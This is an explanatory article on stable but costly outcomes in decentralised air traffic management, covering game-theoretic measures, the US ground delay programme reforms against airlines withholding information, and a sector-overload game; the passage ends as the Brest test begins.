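# Stable but harmful equilibria in decentralised air traffic management, and the safeguards proposed against them

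## Who decides in air traffic management, and when a stable outcome is a bad one

Air traffic management moves aircraft between airports without collisions and without sending more of them into any part of the sky than the controllers there can handle. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides it into organising the airspace, matching the flow of traffic to capacity, and controlling individual aircraft. Decentralised air traffic management would leave much of the matching of flow to capacity to parties that each decide for themselves, such as control centres or airlines. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, predicts that these parties can settle on a plan that none of them would leave on its own, even though another available plan would be better for traffic as a whole. Researchers have proposed several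 safeguards, but nearly all the evidence on how well they work comes from simulation.

### Sectors, centres and airlines

Airspace is divided into sectors, each small enough for one team of controllers to watch. A control centre runs a group of neighbouring sectors, and can split a busy one or merge quiet ones. Each sector has a capacity, roughly the number of aircraft its controllers can safely handle, and flow management starts when forecast traffic exceeds it. The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the rulebook of Europe's Network Manager, lists the possible remedies: flow managers can get more out of the existing capacity (for instance, by opening more sectors), move traffic to where there is room, or hold traffic back.

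Flow managers hold traffic back mostly by keeping aircraft on the ground. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that flow-control systems around the world now share. A flow manager chooses a place, a time window, the flights covered and a maximum rate of entry. Software then queues those flights first come, first served and gives each one a take-off time. Europeans call this a regulation, and its American counterparts are the ground delay programme and the airspace flow programme.

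Airlines decide which flights to operate and file the plans for them, and flow managers on both continents consult them about flow measures. The American collaborative trajectory options program (CTOP) goes further by letting an airline submit several alternatives for each flight, which differ in route, altitude or arrival time. A central decision-maker then picks one. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, point out that this considers airlines' preferences but not those of the control centres. To address this, they propose a negotiation among the centres, overseen by a regulator.

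### Who has the last word today

In Europe, who decides on a measure depends on how large an area it affects. Control centres have a flow management position, a desk that handles local traffic flow, and all these positions have equal status. Under Pierre's manual, a regulation should come out of a discussion among the affected centres, the Network Manager, airlines, airports and the military. If they cannot agree, the local position decides on a regulation in its own area, and the matter can go to higher management if the disagreement lasts. The Network Manager is responsible for measures that span several areas, such as a rerouting or a cap on flight levels, and must secure the benefit to the network through the same consultation. The European Union's regulation on network functions (2019) strikes a similar balance by providing for a single body to coordinate in support of local action.

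The United States has a much clearer hierarchy. The standing order of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, gives its Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, authority to direct the traffic management system and final approval of every measure between facilities. Individual centres keep some discretion inside their own airspace. For example, they can set the spacing between aircraft that pass from one sector to the next. The FAA can also restrict airlines' flights directly. An order by the FAA (2025), in effect from 7 November of that year, reduced or temporarily prohibited certain flights because a lapse in government funding had left the agency short of controllers.

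ICAO's *Different Approaches for Cross-Border Air Traffic Management* (2025), which the United States presented to a regional meeting in Singapore, states that when consensus fails, the Command Center can impose a measure and Europe's Network Manager cannot. This American account is somewhat starker than the European manual, which does make the Network Manager responsible for network-wide measures. But under both documents, the European centres have more say than the American ones. The paper also describes a drawback of the European arrangement. The many providers that run Europe's 54 flight information regions (the large blocks into which states divide the airspace) have to reach agreement, so they plan further ahead and adapt less nimbly to late changes than the single provider that runs the 25 American regions.

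The Asia-Pacific region comes closest to running flow management without a central authority. CANSO, the trade body of air navigation providers, quotes an industry view that the region has no central coordinating body, whether political, regulatory or operational. National units there exchange information and pass requests to one another. China, Hong Kong and Singapore began trial coordination calls in September 2025 and moved to daily calls in February 2026, according to ICAO's *Enhancing Regional ATFM Coordination Through Regional Collaborative Operational Mechanism (RECOM)* (2026). The mechanism is voluntary, and its sponsors expressly rule out central decision-making. Authority is distributed, but the units cooperate by sharing their plans in order to align them, and the system is not designed on the assumption that each unit looks after itself.

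### The case for decentralising, and how far it has got

*Evolutionary Concepts for Decentralized Air Traffic Flow Management* (Adams, Kolitz and colleagues, 1997) describes a range of ways to divide decisions between the FAA and airlines in the United States. At one end, the FAA makes nearly every decision. At the other, it publishes expected demand and capacity, airlines work out their own strategies, and the agency intervenes only for safety. Airlines generally preferred the second end because they wanted to arrange delays around their own business, such as the waves of connecting flights at a hub. Adams and his colleagues thought one modest step in that direction was feasible. They called everything beyond it "highly speculative" and knew of no analysis showing that such a system would fail safely.

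Im (2026), in *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management*, gives the modern reasons for decentralising. The first is scale, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of flights. Five options for each of 30 flights make 5<sup>30</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>21</sup>. Dividing the decision among several parties helps only if each party's share of the problem is smaller than the whole, which depends on the design. Im also argues that a central system may adapt poorly to disruption, but the American paper to ICAO credits the more centralised FAA with the quicker response to late constraints. A decentralised system might keep working when one of its parts fails, but that is a different kind of resilience from adapting to disruption, and neither guarantees the other.

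The stronger argument for decentralising decisions is that airlines have private information about their costs. An airline knows which of its late flights will make a hundred passengers miss their connections and which will only inconvenience people, and it has commercial reasons not to share this. More computing power at the centre would not solve that problem. In some places there is also a political reason to decentralise, because the states would not hand the decision to any existing authority.

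Decentralised control by self-interested centres is still mostly a proposal. Im presents it as a research programme. Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, call their version a conceptual model of future operations and test it on recorded European traffic with simulated decisions. Control centres earn no profit, so "self-interested" in this literature means that a centre cares about congestion in its own airspace and little or not at all about congestion in neighbouring airspace. The papers assume this behaviour and do not measure it in real centres.

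Still, local decisions already interfere with one another. Hoang and colleagues, two of whom work at EUROCONTROL, the organisation that acts as Network Manager, give the example of storms over central Europe. Flow managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich may each impose a regulation to protect their own sectors, and one regulation may push flights into airspace that another is meant to relieve. In their simulations, such interactions could cancel up to half of the benefit that a set of regulations might have achieved. This can happen without anyone acting selfishly, and better sequencing of the measures may prevent much of it. The problem is harder when every party can see the whole situation and still has no reason to change its plan.

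### What makes an outcome stable

Some definitions are needed to state that case exactly. An agent is any party that decides for itself: a sector, a centre, an airline or an aircraft. Agent $i$ chooses an action $x_i$ from a set $A_i$ of possible actions. Write $x_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others, and $J_i(x_i, x_{-i})$ for the cost to agent $i$, which depends on everybody's choice. A best response is an action that makes the agent's own cost as low as possible while the others stay put:

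$$BR_i(x_{-i}) = \arg\min_{a \in A_i} J_i(a, x_{-i}).$$

If every agent is already playing a best response, no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. Such an outcome $x^*$ is individually stable, or in the standard term a Nash equilibrium:

$$J_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \le J_i(a, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } a \in A_i.$$

The definition covers only changes by one agent at a time, so an outcome can count as stable even if two centres could both gain by changing their plans together. Game theorists also allow equilibria in which agents choose at random, but Im and colleagues exclude these from their overload study because a randomised schedule is unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

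Two hypothetical centres, A and B, feed traffic into the same congested airspace. Each can hold its flights for a while or release them at once. The table gives the congestion for A, then for B, in arbitrary units.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 2, 2 (total 4) | 4, 1 (total 5) |
| A releases | 1, 4 (total 5) | 3, 3 (total 6) |

If B holds, A loses 2 by holding and 1 by releasing. If B releases, A loses 4 by holding and 3 by releasing. A should therefore release in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. When both release, each loses 3 and neither can do better by changing its choice alone, even though each would have lost only 2 if both had held.

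This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because even if the centres agree to hold, each then saves 1 by breaking the agreement. The agreement lasts only if breaking it has a consequence outside the table that outweighs this saving. Better information does not help either, since both centres can already see the whole table.

### Measuring how bad it is

The system cost is the sum of all agents' costs:

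$$J_{\text{sys}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(x).$$

In the example, the stable outcome has a system cost of 6 and the best possible outcome has a system cost of 4. The difference, 2, is the optimality gap. The ratio, 1.5, is the price of anarchy, which is the system cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable system cost. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this measure in 1999. A value of 1 means that self-interested decisions do not raise the system cost above the minimum.

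The classic example comes from road traffic and goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower, so everybody takes it and spends an hour. If half of them took the wide road, the average would be three quarters of an hour. The price of anarchy, the ratio of these two averages, is 4/3. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, recall that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in such routing games if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, but can grow without limit for steeper curves.

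Those are worst cases, and real road networks often do much better. For the roads of Sioux Falls, a standard test network, the same paper finds a price of anarchy of about 1.005 at the median traffic level. It also proves that, for a large class of cost curves, the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, so most of the inefficiency occurs at intermediate levels. These results cannot safely be applied to airspace, because the theorems assume huge numbers of drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, and a group of three neighbouring control centres does not fit that assumption. The paper also constructs a network of three roads in which the ratio stays clear of 1 at every level of traffic.

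The ratio also has the practical drawback of being undefined when it compares levels of overload and the best plan removes all overload, because the denominator is then zero. Studies of sector overload therefore do better to report how much overload remains.

A low total can hide a lopsided division, so fairness needs its own number. The usual choice is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. For costs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$, *Controlling congestion on complex networks* (2015) gives it as

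$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\mu}.$$

The Gini index is 0 when costs are equal. If one agent bears the whole cost, the index is $(n-1)/n$, which approaches 1 in a large group but is only 0.5 for two agents and 0.67 for three. A value of 0.4 among three centres is therefore much less fair than someone used to national income figures would assume. In the hold-or-release example, when one centre holds and the other releases, the costs are 1 and 4 and the index is 0.3. The index is 0 both when both centres hold and when both release, so a regulator who watched only the Gini index could not tell the bad equilibrium from the best outcome.

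A regulator can trade some delay against some unfairness, but should not average a dangerously full sector with an empty one. Safety is therefore naturally treated as a constraint: the number of aircraft in a sector must never exceed its capacity. If five aircraft are in a sector that can take three, the overload is 2 and the plan fails, however well it performs elsewhere. A stable outcome can still violate this constraint. Im and colleagues prove that their sectors settle on an equilibrium under certain rules, but state that overload may remain.

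### Four causes of a bad stable outcome

The hold-or-release example shows only one way a stable outcome can be bad, and a safeguard against that problem may do nothing about other kinds.

A conflict of interest causes the bad outcome in that example. Each centre's best choice harms the other more than it helps the centre that makes it, so someone has to make holding aircraft worthwhile for the centres.

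Indifference is a milder problem than conflict. A centre has two plans that are equally good for itself, one of which overloads a neighbour, and it has no reason to pick the harmless one. A small nudge may be enough, as it often was in the simulated sector overload game. ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL’s #thinkNetwork 2026 guide for operational aviation staff now available* announced a nudge of this kind, a EUROCONTROL guide that encourages dispatchers, pilots and controllers to consider how their decisions affect the whole network. Following that advice is easy if the harm comes from indifference, but requires a sacrifice if it comes from conflict.

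Sometimes there are several equilibria and no way to choose among them. Im gives the example of arriving aircraft that can land safely in more than one order, where each airline prefers a different order. Once the others have adapted to an order, no airline gains by deviating from it alone, so the group can get stuck with a poor order merely because it came first.

Finally, all the available options may be poor. Im and colleagues note that agents who bargain over a fixed list can reach an agreement that everyone accepts and still miss a better plan that nobody proposed. Somebody has to add new plans to the list, because better bargaining over the same options won't solve this problem. This is the idea behind the oversight framework.

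Failing to settle at all is a different problem from settling on a bad outcome. Suppose centre A does best by sending its traffic through whichever of two corridors centre B is using, while B does best by avoiding A. Each move by one centre gives the other a reason to move, so the schedule keeps changing. This game has no pure Nash equilibrium, and the remedy is a rule on who may change what, or on when changes must stop. In the hold-or-release game, by contrast, both centres are releasing their traffic after at most one move each, whatever the starting point.

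## How airlines gained by withholding information from ground delay programmes

Until 1998, when bad weather cut the number of aircraft that could land at a US airport, an airline that told the FAA about a late or cancelled flight could lose its place in the landing queue. Airlines usually kept their place if they didn't report the problem, so they withheld information and landing slots went to waste. The FAA and the airlines then rewrote the rules, and researchers measured the results in daily operation, which is rare in a field that relies heavily on simulation.

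### How a ground delay programme works

In 1998, San Francisco's airport had nearly 47 flights scheduled to land in its busiest hour, but it could typically accept only about 30 while a ground delay programme was running. Such a programme makes the surplus aircraft wait at their airports of origin, because they would otherwise circle near their destination, burning fuel and crowding the airspace.

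Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, explains how the FAA sets take-off times. The agency divides each hour into as many arrival slots as the airport can accept flights, assigns each flight a slot and subtracts its fairly predictable flying time from the arrival time. Some flights are exempt, including international ones and those already in the air.

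San Francisco had a ground delay programme on 96 days in the first nine months of 1998. These programmes affected about a fifth of all arrivals there, and the FAA initially assigned those flights an average delay of about two hours.

### The double penalty

Before the reform, the FAA allocated slots with an algorithm called Grover-Jack, which ordered flights by their latest estimated time of arrival, so a flight expected to be late did not take an early slot it could not use. Airlines often knew before the FAA that a flight would be late. If an airline reported this, the flight moved back in the queue and received a delay from the programme on top of the delay it already had. Jensen calls this a double penalty and reports that it discouraged airlines from sending in new estimates.

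*Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs* (Ball, Hoffman and Vossen, 2002) explains that an airline lost its slot under Grover-Jack if it reported a cancellation, just as it did if it reported a delay. If it didn't report the cancellation, it could keep the slot and use it for another of its own flights. *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003) adds that airlines thought the system treated them unfairly and suspected that their information could help their competitors.

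The FAA was therefore planning with old data. It kept slots for flights that would never use them while other aircraft sat on the ground, and good slots often went unused, according to Kim and Hansen's *The Effects of User Competition in Air Traffic Management Initiatives*. One honest airline could not have changed this, because it would have been penalised while its competitors moved up. The evidence for this motive for withholding reports is the rule and the airlines' stated reasons, not a count of withheld reports.

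### Ration-by-schedule, substitution and compression

The fix came from collaborative decision making, a joint effort by the FAA and the airlines that grew from data-sharing experiments begun in 1993. FAA and airline staff worked out the new rules in simulated exercises. Trials started at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, and the FAA extended the new programmes to all major US airports that September.

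The first part of the repair is ration-by-schedule. The software orders flights by their arrival times in the original timetable, then gives each flight in turn the earliest free slot it could meet according to that timetable. A reported delay or cancellation no longer changes the order. Each slot also belongs to the airline rather than to the particular flight.

The next step is substitution, in which an airline cancels flights or rearranges them among its own slots. Airlines could already do this before the reform but, according to Adams and colleagues, had to submit substitutions one at a time for approval.

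Some slots will still be empty because their owners have no flight that can use them. The compression algorithm fills these slots as follows:

1. It looks for a later flight of the same airline that could move up into the empty slot.
2. If there is none, it moves up the first flight of any other airline that could use the slot.
3. In the second case, the original owner receives the slot which that flight has just left, and the search starts again from there.

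An airline that gives up a slot it cannot use receives a later one, which it may be able to use. Compression never moves a flight to a later time.

An invented example shows the difference. Fog closes an airport until 9:10, after which one aircraft can land every ten minutes. Airlines A, B and C have five flights due. The table gives their landing times in four cases.

| Flight | Timetable | A1 late: old rule, A reports it | A1 late: old rule, A hides it; or new rule | A1 cancelled: slot stays empty | A1 cancelled: after compression |
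|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9:00 | 9:40 | 9:10 | – | – |
| B1 | 9:02 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:20 | 9:10 |
| C1 | 9:04 | 9:20 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:20 |
| B2 | 9:06 | 9:30 | 9:40 | 9:40 | 9:40 |
| A2 | 9:28 | 9:50 | 9:50 | 9:50 | 9:30 |

Suppose a fault makes flight A1 ten minutes late and able to land at 9:10. Under the old rule, if the airline reported the delay, A1 would move behind B1, C1 and B2 and land 40 minutes late. If the airline said nothing, A1 would keep the 9:10 slot and land only ten minutes late. Under ration-by-schedule, A1 gets the 9:10 slot either way, so the airline loses nothing by reporting the delay.

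Suppose airline A cancels A1 after the FAA has handed out the slots. Its other flight, A2, cannot arrive early enough to use A1's 9:10 slot. If the slot stays empty, the four remaining flights are delayed by a total of 100 minutes. Compression moves B1 into the empty slot and gives A the 9:20 slot in exchange. A2 cannot use that one either, so C1 moves up and A receives the 9:30 slot, which A2 can use. Total delay falls to 60 minutes. Airline A gets half of the 40 minutes saved, so it now has a reason to report the cancellation.

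Under the old rule, an airline could also gain by delaying its report of a cancellation. If A2 had been due at 9:08 and A had reported the cancellation early, A would have lost the 9:10 slot and A2 would have landed at 9:40. By waiting to report the cancellation until it had the slot, A could have landed A2 at 9:10.

Ration-by-schedule has a fairness property that may help explain why airlines accepted it. Vossen and colleagues point out that the only way to reduce one flight's delay is to raise another flight's delay above the first flight's original delay. In the example, B2 initially waits 34 minutes. Swapping slots with C1 would cut that to 24 but make C1 wait 36. This kind of fairness counts a minute of delay equally for every flight, although delay is worse for some flights than for others. Airlines can correct for that within their own schedules through substitution.

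### What the reform achieved

*Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) reports that the FAA's Command Center ran compression 1,385 times between 20 January 1998 and 15 July 1999, in 539 programmes at 21 airports. Compression reduced planned ground delay by 12.7% on average, or about 3.2 million minutes in total. The paper estimates that airlines could have obtained roughly half of this reduction by rearranging their own flights under the earlier procedures, so the exchange of slots between airlines accounts for about 1.6 million minutes.

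NEXTOR, a research centre run by universities, industry and the FAA, had found much the same pattern for January to May 1998 in an earlier assessment, *Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management* (1998). Compression cut assigned delay by about 13% at San Francisco and 12% at Newark. Without it, 6 percentage points of the reduction at San Francisco and 5 at Newark would have been impossible.

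Jensen estimates that at four airports from January to September 1998, compression saved 5.6% of the assigned delay and substitution saved 9.3%. His compression figure for San Francisco is 5.2%, far below NEXTOR's 13%, presumably because the studies classify changes in arrival times differently. The monthly figure there rose from 3.2% in January to 12.3% in September, with a dip in the spring, so the early months may understate what the procedure could do once people were used to it. Jensen had no data from before the reform, so he could not tell how much of the substitution would have happened anyway.

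NEXTOR found that, with the airlines' new messages, the FAA learned of cancellations an average of 47 minutes before scheduled departure at Newark and 44 minutes before at San Francisco. It estimated that without those messages, the FAA would have learned of them 29 to 64 minutes after scheduled departure at Newark and 19 to 49 minutes after at San Francisco. Learning of cancellations an hour or more earlier matters a great deal when flow managers plan only a few hours ahead.

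But besides improving incentives, the reform gave airlines a direct electronic channel for reporting cancellations. Previously, they could report one only by telephone or as part of a substitution message. The comparison uses the same flights with the new messages removed from the record, so it does not show how airlines behaved under the old rule. It shows that airlines used the channel early, but it cannot separate the effect of the channel from the effect of removing the penalty. Predictions of departure times also improved, but that trend began before the trials, when airlines had already started to send data.

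The delay savings need similar caution because they concern delay that the FAA planned to impose on the ground, some of which could have turned into delay in the air. NEXTOR found that airborne delay at San Francisco was substantially higher in early 1998 than a year earlier, but most of the increase had appeared by November 1997, before the reform, and the centre drew no conclusion about the cause. Another reason for caution is that two of the larger assessment's five authors worked for the FAA and two for Metron, a firm that helped to develop the new system, according to *Enhancements to the FAA Ground-Delay Program Under Collaborative Decision Making*.

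Total delay may not be the best measure of the benefit. United Airlines estimated that it saved 11,000 minutes in the first month and a half of the trials, worth $3 million to $4 million. That is about $270 to $360 a minute, compared with the standard industry figure of $25. Either United's estimate was too high or most of the value came from choosing which flights to delay.

### Where withholding can still pay

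The reform removed the most obvious reward for silence but left others. Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, warned that an airline could still gain by postponing news of its delays and cancellations. They compared the airlines' position to a prisoner's dilemma, and thought that goodwill, pressure from other airlines and light supervision by the FAA might not sustain cooperation for long. Cheating would be hard to detect, since most of the relevant information belongs to the airline. They suggested running compression more often, to limit the damage from missing information, and checking for unreported late departures. Their preferred long-term solution was to reward prompt reports. They did not measure any actual cheating.

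In *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, Schummer and Vohra (2013) proved that airlines cannot gain from a certain kind of false report under compression, but that compression fails to protect one form of the property rights it was meant to respect. They also note that an airline that can keep a slot out of the exchange will not always have a reason to release it, even under the alternative procedure they designed. In the five-flight example, if airline A had no second flight, it would gain nothing by reporting the cancellation and giving up the 9:10 slot, even though B1 and C1 would both land sooner. This is the indifference problem rather than a conflict of interest, so a small reward might be enough to get A to report.

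*Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) proves that airlines can manipulate any fully efficient rule for reassigning slots by misreporting each of three kinds of information: when their flights can arrive, how much delay costs them, and which flights they have cancelled. A regulator therefore has to give up some efficiency to get honest reports. The paper treats this as a partial justification for the FAA's practice of not asking airlines about their delay costs.

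Compression deals with flights that cannot use their slots, but two airlines may also want to exchange slots that both can use, because a delay would hurt one of them much more than the other. Baek and Balakrishnan (2019) observe that airlines could rearrange their uncancelled flights only within their own schedules. A small airline often has too few flights to do this. *Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* proposes a partial solution by treating compression as mediated trading and extending it so that airlines can make conditional offers.

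Exemptions also distort how delay is divided among airlines. The FAA often exempts flights from distant airports, because they would have to be held on the ground hours before anyone could be sure of the weather, and the remaining flights absorb their share of the delay. Vossen and colleagues found that, in eight programmes at Boston in early 2001, exemptions added an average of 11.7 minutes of delay per flight for one major airline and 18.2 minutes for a smaller one. This unfairness can also discourage airlines from sharing information, since they had stopped cooperating with the old system partly because they thought it unfair.

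Under earlier programmes, a flight that filed its plan late could take the next open slot. NBAA's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide from the American business aviation association, explains that a mode introduced in 2011 first assigns such a flight the programme's average delay and only then looks for a slot. Filing late therefore no longer gets a flight a better-than-average delay. Almost all delay programmes now use this mode.

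### Asking airlines what delay costs them

A planner who wants the lowest system cost needs to know how airlines value delay. The Collaborative Trajectory Options Program, which lets airlines state preferences among several routes for a flight, moves towards collecting that information. When the programme was still a proposal, Kim and Hansen asked what would happen if airlines adjusted their stated preferences to get better routes.

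Their model has $N$ identical flights and two routes around an obstruction. Route 1 takes longer than route 2, with extra flying times $t_1 > t_2$. Each route has one departure slot every $h$ minutes. A minute in the air costs $r$ times as much as a minute on the ground, and the operators report this ratio to the traffic manager. If $X_i$ flights use route $i$, the average wait on the ground is about $hX_i/2$, so a flight on that route can expect a cost of

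$$C_i = r t_i + \tfrac{1}{2}hX_i.$$

Operators will want to change routes until the two costs are equal. Transport researchers call the result a user equilibrium: no traveller can lower their own cost by switching, as in the example of the wide and narrow roads. Setting $C_1 = C_2$ gives

$$X_2 - X_1 = \frac{2r(t_1 - t_2)}{h}.$$

The traffic manager instead minimises the total, $X_1C_1 + X_2C_2$. At the minimum, adding a flight to either route raises the total by the same amount, $rt_i + hX_i$, and therefore

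$$X_2 - X_1 = \frac{r(t_1 - t_2)}{h}.$$

The two answers differ by a factor of two. If every operator reports $2r$ instead of $r$, the manager's calculation produces the user equilibrium. The plan looks optimal to the manager because it is optimal for the reported costs.

In an example with 40 flights, slots are two minutes apart, the long route adds ten minutes of flying, and a minute of flying costs twice as much as a minute of ground delay. The best plan sends 25 flights by the short route and 15 by the long one. Measured in minutes of ground delay, each flight then costs 25 on the short route and 35 on the long one, for a total of 1,150. An operator who exaggerates the cost of flying time improves its chance of getting the short route. If all operators report a ratio of 4 instead of 2, 30 flights take the short route and 10 take the long one. Every flight then costs 30, no operator gains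 by switching, and the total is 1,200. The optimality gap is 50 minutes, or about 4% of the lowest cost.

Kim and Hansen also simulated 50 flights with four routes. They compared the user equilibrium with a simple rule that gives each flight the best remaining option, in the order that operators submit their preferences. The simple rule had a lower total cost at every level of private route preference they tested. A planner who rejects it as inefficient may therefore be comparing it with an unattainable optimum. But Kim and Hansen assumed that operators submit in random order, and operators who knew the rule would have a reason to submit before others.

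This is a theoretical argument, and it does not show that airlines have inflated their costs in practice. The factor of two depends on identical flights and no hidden preferences. With hidden preferences, the factor could be different, and the reported ratio could sometimes even fall below the true one. The model also treats each flight as a separate decision-maker. The gap between the reported and true ratios arises because a flight that joins the short route delays other flights there, and its operator does not count that delay. For an airline with a third of the traffic, some of that delay would fall on its own flights, so it would have less reason to exaggerate.

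## Making each sector count the congestion it causes in others

An airline that sends a flight by the short route delays other airlines' flights on that route and has no reason to count that delay. The same is true of a control centre whose departures crowd a neighbour's airspace. One remedy is to include the harm to others in what each agent tries to minimise. In their study of sector overload, Im and colleagues do this with a single number, the cooperation weight, and test how large it has to be.

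### The overload game

Each sector is an agent that schedules a set of flights. Every flight belongs to one sector, for example the one it departs from, but may cross many others. The sector can hold each of its flights on the ground for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 minutes. The aircraft then enters and leaves every sector on its route that much later. With 45 flights, a sector has 7<sup>45</sup> possible schedules, or about 10<sup>38</sup>.

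Let $N_i^\tau(x)$ be the number of aircraft in sector $i$ during minute $\tau$ when the sectors choose the joint schedule $x$, and let $D_i$ be the sector's capacity. The sector's overload is the excess over capacity, added up over the day:

$$L_i(x) = \sum_{\tau} \max\bigl(0,\; N_i^\tau(x) - D_i\bigr)\,\Delta\tau,$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is one minute. If five aircraft spend ten minutes in a sector that can take three, the overload is 20 aircraft-minutes. Spare room at another time of day does not reduce it.

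The cost to sector $i$ is its own overload plus a fraction of everybody else's:

$$J_i(x) = L_i(x) + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} L_j(x), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is the cooperation weight. At $\lambda = 0$ a sector's cost includes only its own overload, while at $\lambda = 1$ it counts a neighbour's overload as much as its own, and every sector's cost equals the system cost. The formula does not include delay, so a sector's cost is the same whether it holds a flight for half an hour or lets it go on time, if the overload is the same.

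The sectors take turns. On its turn, a sector looks at the shared flight plans, treats the other sectors' schedules as fixed and searches for the delays that minimise its own cost. It changes its schedule only if doing so lowers its cost. The game ends when a full round passes without a change, or as soon as no overload remains.

The only restriction is the no-new-overload rule, which bars a sector from making a change that pushes any sector over capacity during a minute in which that sector was previously within capacity. A change may still make an existing overload worse.

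### Why the sectors stop changing their plans

To prove that the turns come to an end, Im and colleagues use the theory of potential games. A game has an exact potential if there is one quantity $\Phi$, common to all agents, that changes by exactly as much as the mover's cost whenever a single agent changes its action:

$$J_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - J_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \Phi(x_i', x_{-i}) - \Phi(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

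Any agent's improvement then lowers $\Phi$. Because the number of schedules is finite, $\Phi$ cannot keep falling, so the agents must reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can improve alone.

At $\lambda = 1$ the potential $\Phi$ is the total overload, and the sectors settle with or without the no-new-overload rule. A schedule without overload gives $\Phi$ its lowest possible value, zero. But the sectors may not find such a schedule, because they can get stuck at one where any improvement would need two of them to move together.

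At $\lambda = 0$ matters are less simple. Im, in an overview of this research, describes the game as having "potential or ordinal potential structure", but without the rule a very small example has neither. Suppose sector 1 has room for one aircraft in a certain minute. Agents 1 and 2 each send either one aircraft or none into it, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and sector 2 is never overloaded. The costs are

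$$J_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad J_2 = 0.$$

Now let the agents move in turn until they are back where they started.

| Change in $(x_1, x_2)$ | Who moves | Change in the mover's cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | Agent 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | Agent 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | Agent 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | Agent 2 | 0 |

A potential would have to return to its starting value at the end of the loop, so the four changes would have to add up to zero, but they add up to −1. An ordinal potential, which only has to move in the same direction as the mover's cost, is also impossible because it would have to stay level three times, fall once and still end where it began. In the current version of their paper, Im and colleagues claim an unconditional potential only for $\lambda = 1$.

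This example still has an equilibrium, even though it has no potential. Agent 1 can never do better than to keep its own aircraft out of sector 1, whatever agent 2 does. The same reasoning applies to any game that covers a single minute. Having as few of its own flights as possible in its own sector is always a best response for a sector, and once every sector has done that, none can gain by changing its choice.

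This safeguard stops working when overload is added up over a day. A delay then moves an aircraft from one minute to another, and which minute is better depends on where the other sectors' flights are. So no schedule is always best, and the sectors can keep changing their schedules in response to each other.

In an invented example, sectors 1 and 2 each have room for one aircraft. Sector 1 schedules flight 1 and sector 2 schedules flight 2, and each flight can leave either on time or five minutes late. If both leave on time, they both cross sector 1 from 9:00 to 9:05. Flight 1 then crosses sector 2 from 9:20 to 9:25, and flight 2 crosses it from 9:25 to 9:30. A third aircraft, whose scheduler has no stake in either sector, is in sector 2 from 9:30 to 9:32. The table gives the overload in aircraft-minutes, first for sector 1 and then for sector 2.

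| | Flight 2 on time | Flight 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 on time | 5, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Flight 1 late | 0, 5 | 5, 2 |

When $\lambda = 0$ and both flights start on time, sector 1 delays flight 1 to remove its overload. That puts both flights in sector 2 at 9:25, so sector 2 delays flight 2, which reduces sector 2's overload from 5 to 2. The flights now meet in sector 1 again, and sector 1 puts flight 1 back on time. Sector 2 can then put flight 2 back on time. The sequence starts again, and the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

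The no-new-overload rule stops the chase at the first step. Sector 1 may not delay flight 1, because sector 2 had room at 9:25 and would no longer have it. The proof in the paper's appendix generalises this. Under the rule, the list of overloaded minutes in each sector can lose entries but never gain any, so it can change only a finite number of times. While the list stays the same, overload is a plain sum of aircraft counts, and the game does have an exact potential:

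$$\Phi(x) = \lambda \sum_i L_i(x) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{(i,\tau) \in O} C_{ii}^\tau(x)\,\Delta\tau.$$

Here $O$ is the list of overloaded sectors and minutes, and $C_{ii}^\tau$ is the number of sector $i$'s own flights inside sector $i$ in minute $\tau$. Therefore, only finitely many improvements can occur between changes to the list as well. This argument works for overload summed over time and for every $\lambda$ below 1.

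But the rule guarantees only that the schedule is stable against the changes it allows, and it can keep the sectors from reaching a better schedule. In the two-flight case, they are stuck with both flights on time and 5 aircraft-minutes of overload. Delaying flight 2 would cut the total to 2, but the rule also forbids that change, because flight 2 would then meet the third aircraft at 9:30. Without the rule, sector 2 would make the change at $\lambda = 1$.

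### What happened over Brest

Im and colleagues first tested the game on traffic from 27 July 2023 in the Brest flight information region in western France, which included 1,247 flights and 28 sectors. They gave every sector a capacity of 10 aircraft. They ran each setting ten times because the sectors searched for schedules with a genetic algorithm, which relies partly on chance.

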